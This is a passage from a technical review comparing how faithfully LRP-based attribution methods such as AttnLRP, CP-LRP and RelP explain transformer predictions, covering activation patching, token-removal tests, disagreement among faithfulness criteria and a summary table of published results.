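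$$H(\Pi_A, \Pi_B) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no paths. Randomising the weights brought it close to the distance between two entirely random networks, even where the maps remained similar. The paths had changed, but adding up their contributions at each pixel hid the change. This helps explain why randomisation tests give confusing results, but it doesn't make the map more informative to the reader.

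### Checking scores against interventions inside the model

Leave-one-out and the perturbation tests change parts of the input. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, instead tested LRP on internal components of language models. Their reference is *activation patching*, which runs the model on a prompt $x$ but replaces the output of one component $n$ with its value for a second prompt $x'$. The effect of the component is the resulting change in some measure $L$ of the model's answer:

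$$c(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

Each component needs its own run, which is slow in a large model. A faster technique, *attribution patching*, estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of $L$. RelP (short for relevance patching) replaces the gradient with the LRP coefficient $\rho$, the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to obtain its relevance:

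$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \rho(n)$$

LayerNorm shows why this can help. In the earlier embedding with values 5, 3 and 1, the first entry becomes 1.22 after normalisation. Replacing the 5 with a 1 lowers that normalised entry by 1.93. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of only 0.41, because it measures how the standard deviation responds to a tiny change and applies that rate to a large one. Holding the standard deviation constant gives a predicted fall of 1.63. The ordinary gradient would be more accurate for a very small change, but patching usually makes large ones.

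The main test used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used activation patching to measure the true effects in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, and correlated these with the estimates from attribution patching and RelP.

For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP was also clearly better on the running embedding that the skip connections carry from layer to layer. Its gains were smaller on the outputs of attention layers, and the researchers suggest choosing the attention rules more carefully.

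This test provides a different kind of evidence from a perturbation test on input tokens. It takes the replacement value from a real sentence instead of using a blank, and it compares the sizes of the predicted and measured effects, not just their order. It also checks a component's score by changing that component, and it requires no assumption about which words the model should have used.

However, the study doesn't show which of the two attention rules is more faithful. It used CP-LRP's rule for attention and an equal split for gated layers, and compared the result with ordinary gradients, not with AttnLRP. The large improvement may come more from how it handled LayerNorm than from how it handled attention. RelP also multiplies the coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts, whereas an ordinary relevance map multiplies it by the full activation. RelP's good estimates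 of patching effects are therefore more direct evidence for the coefficients than for the maps.

A second experiment looked for a *circuit*, a small set of components that carries out a task. The task was to match a verb to its subject in Pythia-70M, and the components were features that a separate network had extracted from the model's activations. The researchers kept the highest-scoring components $C$ active, set the others to their average values, and calculated how much of the model's performance remained:

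$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance. RelP's circuits scored about as well as those from integrated gradients. RelP needed two forward passes and one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten steps for each estimate.

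### What it means to remove a token

Networks are rarely trained on texts with most of their words blanked out or images full of black squares, so a change in output may come from the lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Using the gap between the two removal orders reduces this problem, because both orders remove the same amount of input at each step. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since removing a few patches from an object can disturb a network differently from removing the same number scattered over the sky.

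The method of removal also matters, even in a single attention head. For the earlier head with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the table shows how much removing each token lowers the output from 2.5.

| What the test removes | Token with value 4 | Token with value −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value, with attention unchanged | 3 | −0.5 |
| The whole embedding, by setting it to zero | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| The token itself, by excluding it from attention | 4.5 | −1.5 |

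The first row is identical to CP-LRP's explanation, so a test of that kind would always favour CP-LRP in this head. In the last row, the remaining token receives all the attention, which makes both effects larger. Achtibat and colleagues set embeddings to zero in their tests of AttnLRP, while the leave-one-out study excluded tokens from attention, so their results could differ even on the same model. The replacement value can also change which method scores better. Kakati and Puhan's method beat MambaLRP with mean-coloured patches but not with blurred ones.

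Tests that compare a map with a known answer don't require removing parts of the input. Arras and colleagues built one from real sentences in which a language model must choose between two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are". They explain the difference between the two logits and measure how much of the positive relevance falls on the verb's subject. Grammar determines the answer, so nobody has to draw an outline or choose a replacement value. But a model could also infer whether the subject is singular or plural from another word nearby, and a faithful map would then have to highlight that word.

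The benchmark covers BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, and it compares LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention weights as constants. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' contributions to the logit back to individual tokens. Its token scores therefore explain only part of the prediction, which makes it harder to compare fairly with LRP.

A test's scoring rules can also favor a particular method. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP had the highest pointing-game score, 0.961, but it gives every pixel in a region the same score, and the highest-scoring region counted as a hit if any of its pixels touched the object. KernelSHAP no longer ranked first when one pixel was drawn at random from that region instead. HiLRP's developers had likewise found that a fixed blob in the middle of the image scored well in this game.

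The choice of control matters too. In the single-cell study, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues created artificial cells whose genes influenced one another in a known way, and gave the analysis only part of that knowledge. LRP scores were better than two random controls at identifying the genes that an altered gene directly regulates, but no better than a stricter control that rewired the network while keeping each gene's number of connections. The scores picked out genes that responded strongly but did not separate direct effects from indirect ones.

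### Why the criteria disagree

Even a perfectly run test would not settle which attention rules are more faithful, because different tests measure different properties of an explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that several pairs of widely used criteria are rank-non-equivalent.

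A small example shows how it happens. Let a model have three inputs, all equal to 1, and the output

$$f = 4\max(a, b) + 3c$$

The output is 7. Suppose one explanation names $a$ as the important input and another names $c$. Two correct measurements rank these explanations differently. If a test removes the named input, the explanation that names $c$ scores better. Removing $c$ lowers the output to 4, while removing $a$ changes nothing, because $b$ takes over. If the test instead keeps only the named input, the explanation that names $a$ scores better, because $a$ alone gives 4 and $c$ alone gives 3.

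Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion down into three choices. The table applies their scheme to five of the eight criteria they analyse.

| Criterion | Altered inputs | Favourable result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the named inputs kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Removal in order of relevance | Growing sets removed | The score falls early | Average |
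| Infidelity | Random changes | The scores predict the size of the change | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Random sets of one size replaced | Sets with more relevance cause larger falls | Correlation |

Changing any of these choices can reverse a ranking. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use different altered inputs, as the example showed. Infidelity gets worse when scores are the wrong size, while a removal test uses only their order. Multiplying every score by ten would make an explanation's infidelity much worse without changing its Faithfulness Correlation.

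BERT's results on SST fit this pattern. The leave-one-out correlation is based on removing one token at a time and depends on the relative sizes of the scores, while the perturbation test removes tokens together and uses only their ranking by score. CP-LRP can therefore do better on the correlation and AttnLRP on the perturbation test without either measurement being wrong.

How a method treats interactions matters just as much. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending, where American law requires banks to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the history and the credit use, so a letter with two reasons would name the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting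 either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

AttnLRP's equal split agrees with the Shapley values here, but not with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is more useful in this case if an applicant wants to know what to correct. It fails when either of two factors is enough to cause the penalty, because correcting only one then has no effect. The choice of baseline also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing a rejected applicant with one who was only just approved, because this shows where the rejected application fell short.

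They conclude that faithfulness is one requirement that doesn't specify exactly what an explanation claims, so evaluators should state the claim and justify the test by how people will use the explanation. This accounts well for disagreements like the one between tests that remove inputs and tests that keep them. It is less helpful when a test measures badly, for example because a result reflects an unnatural input or because the scores are mostly noise, as HiLRP's developers concluded for Faithfulness Correlation on their models. It also covers only tests that alter the input, which excludes activation patching.

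The final table lists the direct comparisons of attention rules and three related results. The margin column gives the winner's score first. Higher scores are better except in pixel flipping.

| Study | Model | Test | Winner | Margin | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | Perturbation gap | AttnLRP | 2.50 / 1.72 | AttnLRP's developers |
| Achtibat and colleagues | ViT-B/16, with LRP-γ | Perturbation gap | AttnLRP | 6.19 / 6.06 | AttnLRP's developers |
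| *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* | BERT, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out | CP-LRP | 0.52 / 0.22 | Independent |
| Same | BERT, SST | Perturbation gap | AttnLRP | 0.83 / 0.79 | Independent |
| Same | BERT, IMDB | Correlation with leave-one-out | CP-LRP | 0.26 / 0.25 | Independent |
| Same | BERT, IMDB | Perturbation gap | CP-LRP | 6.75 / 6.36 | Independent |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, single-cell study | Pythia-410M | Perturbation gap | AttnLRP | 1.283 / 1.198 | Lead author has published with CP-LRP's developers |
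| Same | Gemma2-2B | Perturbation gap | CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.085 / 0.945 | Same |
| Same | scGPT | Perturbation gap | AttnLRP | 5.140 / 4.948 | Same |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | ViT-B/16 | Localisation | New method, attention fixed | 0.711 / 0.644 for AttnLRP | The new method's developers, partly from the institute behind AttnLRP |
| Same | ViT-B/16 | Pixel flipping | AttnLRP | 6.43 / 7.48 for the new method | Same |
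| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, RelP | GPT-2 Large, feed-forward layers | Correlation with activation patching | RelP, attention fixed | 0.956 / 0.006 for gradients | RelP's developers, one of whom co-developed CP-LRP |
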